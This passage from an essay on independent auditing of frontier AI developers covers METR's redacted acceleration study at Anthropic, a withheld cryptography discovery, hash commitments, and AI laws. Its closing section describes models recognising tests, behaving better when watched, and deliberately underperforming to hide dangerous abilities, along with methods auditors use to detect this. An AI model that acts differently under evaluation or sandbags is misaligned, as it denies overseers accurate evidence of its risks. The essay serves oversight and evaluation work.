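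The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its method of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would still have reached about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's contribution.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from accelerating further.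 (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Readers can still conclude quite a lot, because METR's team took no fee, saw the internal data and believes there has been a large acceleration. The team published wide ranges that reflect its uncertainty. Mowshowitz adds that the team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so it was not trying to confirm an existing belief.

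Readers cannot check how much of the speed-up came from AI or whether progress will soon hit an obstacle, and they cannot fully check the speed-up itself. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos, and that this explanation fails only when unreleased models are included.

Mowshowitz also reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. METR itself was more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Readers can't guess from Anthropic's interests which way the redactions skew the published evidence. The assessment appeared two weeks before the company's shares began trading, and faster progress could attract investors as easily as it could alarm regulators.

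### Findings too dangerous to publish

A month later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a discovery that outsiders could barely check. Each company had been testing models it had not yet released when its researchers, working separately, discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The companies said that these weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government but were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

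On 2 December, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

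The British agency's confirmation is valuable because the agency doesn't sell AI models and has no obvious reason to advertise Anthropic's or OpenAI's. However, it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Outsiders can't tell whether British mathematicians worked through the result or accepted the NSA's assessment, so they can't count the confirmation as a second team's work. The two companies' separate discoveries might be better independent evidence, but the statement doesn't make clear whether both found the same weaknesses.

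The companies' own plans are also evidence. They moved their deadline for switching their systems to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The work is expensive and disruptive, and a company that thought the weaknesses trivial would have less reason to take it on. Anthropic and OpenAI also had an interest in sounding calm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reports that they argued against restrictions on such research by American AI companies.

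Withholding the details caused confusion. Anthropic had published separate research on possible weaknesses in post-quantum algorithms on 30 November, so when the NSA issued its vague warning two days later, it was unclear whether the two were connected. Johnson describes speculation that widely used methods such as RSA were completely broken, and that banks might be vulnerable within days or weeks. Neither the companies nor the US government has revealed whether the discovery breaks an algorithm or only weakens an assumption behind it.

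Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its findings affected no system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains why the HAWK attack was much easier to verify. That attack recovers secret keys for a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it works. The AES attack only reduces the effort an attacker needs. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but people still have to check that it proves the right statement.

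A company can sometimes prove that it has a complete attack, without revealing how the attack works, by solving a new problem set by an outsider. For RSA, the outsider could choose two large secret prime numbers, send the company only their product and ask for the two primes. A correct answer would be almost impossible to fake, but it would also tell attackers which algorithm to study. The method doesn't work for a discovery that makes an attack easier but still infeasible.

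### Confidential review and delayed disclosure

When publication would be dangerous, the usual alternative is to let a few outsiders read everything and publish only their judgement. METR, for example, read the unredacted report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then described the redactions in the public version and explained its review process in an appendix. Readers have to trust the reviewer's competence and honesty, so a confidential review is worth more if the reviewer has previously published conclusions that a company disliked.

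Secrecy can also have a time limit. Security researchers commonly give a software maker a few months to repair a flaw before they publish it. Fixing a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm takes longer because thousands of organisations have to replace the algorithm. Britain's timetable sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. Even then, publication could do some harm, since anyone who had recorded encrypted messages earlier might be able to read them. A company could still name a date on which an independent panel would decide whether to publish, so that secrecy didn't continue by default.

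In the meantime, a company can post a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of a document, as Anthropic did for some of the flaws that Mythos found. One common method, SHA-256, turns a document of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second document that produces the same string. If Larkfield posted the string today and the document in two years, anyone could check that it hadn't rewritten the document in between to fit what had happened.

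If a fingerprinted document is short and easy to guess, such as the name of one algorithm, an attacker can compute the fingerprint of every likely name and look for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before computing the fingerprint. A company could also post ten fingerprints of contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the correct one. To prevent that, it should number its fingerprints publicly and promise to reveal every document by a fixed date.

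The joint cryptography statement contained no fingerprint. Posting one on 5 December would not have revealed the affected algorithms or the dates of discovery, but it would have let the public later compare the phrase "aren't an immediate threat" with what the companies knew when they wrote it.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws on frontier models requires a full audit like the one in the January proposal. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire any. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required an annual outside audit from 2026.

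New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing to bring it closer to California's SB 53, is due to take effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The agreed version sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services but doesn't require outside audits.

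The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including by trying to make them misbehave, and to document the results. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds evaluation by independent outsiders, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

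From August 2026, the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate such models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine developers that refuse access. Evaluators backed by these powers don't have to stay on good terms with the developer. The effect will depend on how often the Commission uses them.

Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools.

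Under these terms, Anthropic can't block publication but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are considerably better than those of the acceleration study, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public.

### Objections and replies

One objection to independent verification is that every outsider who learns a secret can leak it. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

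Evaluators who work on the company's own laptops, as METR's team at Anthropic does, have less need to store secrets elsewhere. Companies also leak information themselves, and the public first learned of Mythos from a draft that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store. A few evaluators add some risk, but it has to be compared with the risk from the hundreds or thousands of employees who already have access to sensitive information.

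Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. METR's acceleration study took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Even at $1 million a year for an expert, the labour would have cost about half a million dollars, while Anthropic expected $10.9 billion in revenue in one quarter of 2026. The expense would be much harder on a small developer, which is a good reason to require less of it, as California does. Skilled people may be harder to find than money. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers it urgent to train more auditors without lowering standards. Until that happens, each new audit requirement will add to the demand for the same few experts.

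Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest. Anthropic's comparison with banking supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks, has a weakness, because a bank can't make its supervisors leave.

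METR's record partly answers Gyges. In May 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so one angry company could not end all its work. But METR had agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, and nobody knows how Anthropic would react to a public finding that it should stop selling a model. Only a legal right of access would fully answer Gyges. Similar questions apply to Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, which has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025.

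A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. A model could behave better when tested without anyone at the company intending it, so even an independent auditor with full access might accurately record behaviour that doesn't occur elsewhere. Models can also perform worse on purpose, which would hide a dangerous ability.

Because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, testers can build scenarios from real tasks, change one clue at a time to see whether the behaviour changes, and examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test. Anthropic did something like changing one clue when it reran parts of its July break-ins with stronger evidence that the targets were real. Auditors can also check records of what the model did in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. None of these methods is reliable alone, and several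 may fail on a more capable model.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this weakens a company's reassurances more than its warnings about what the model can do. A model that breaks into a hardened network has the ability to do so, even if it knew the network was a simulation. The tester learns much less from a refusal or a failed attempt, because the model may have recognized the test and held back.
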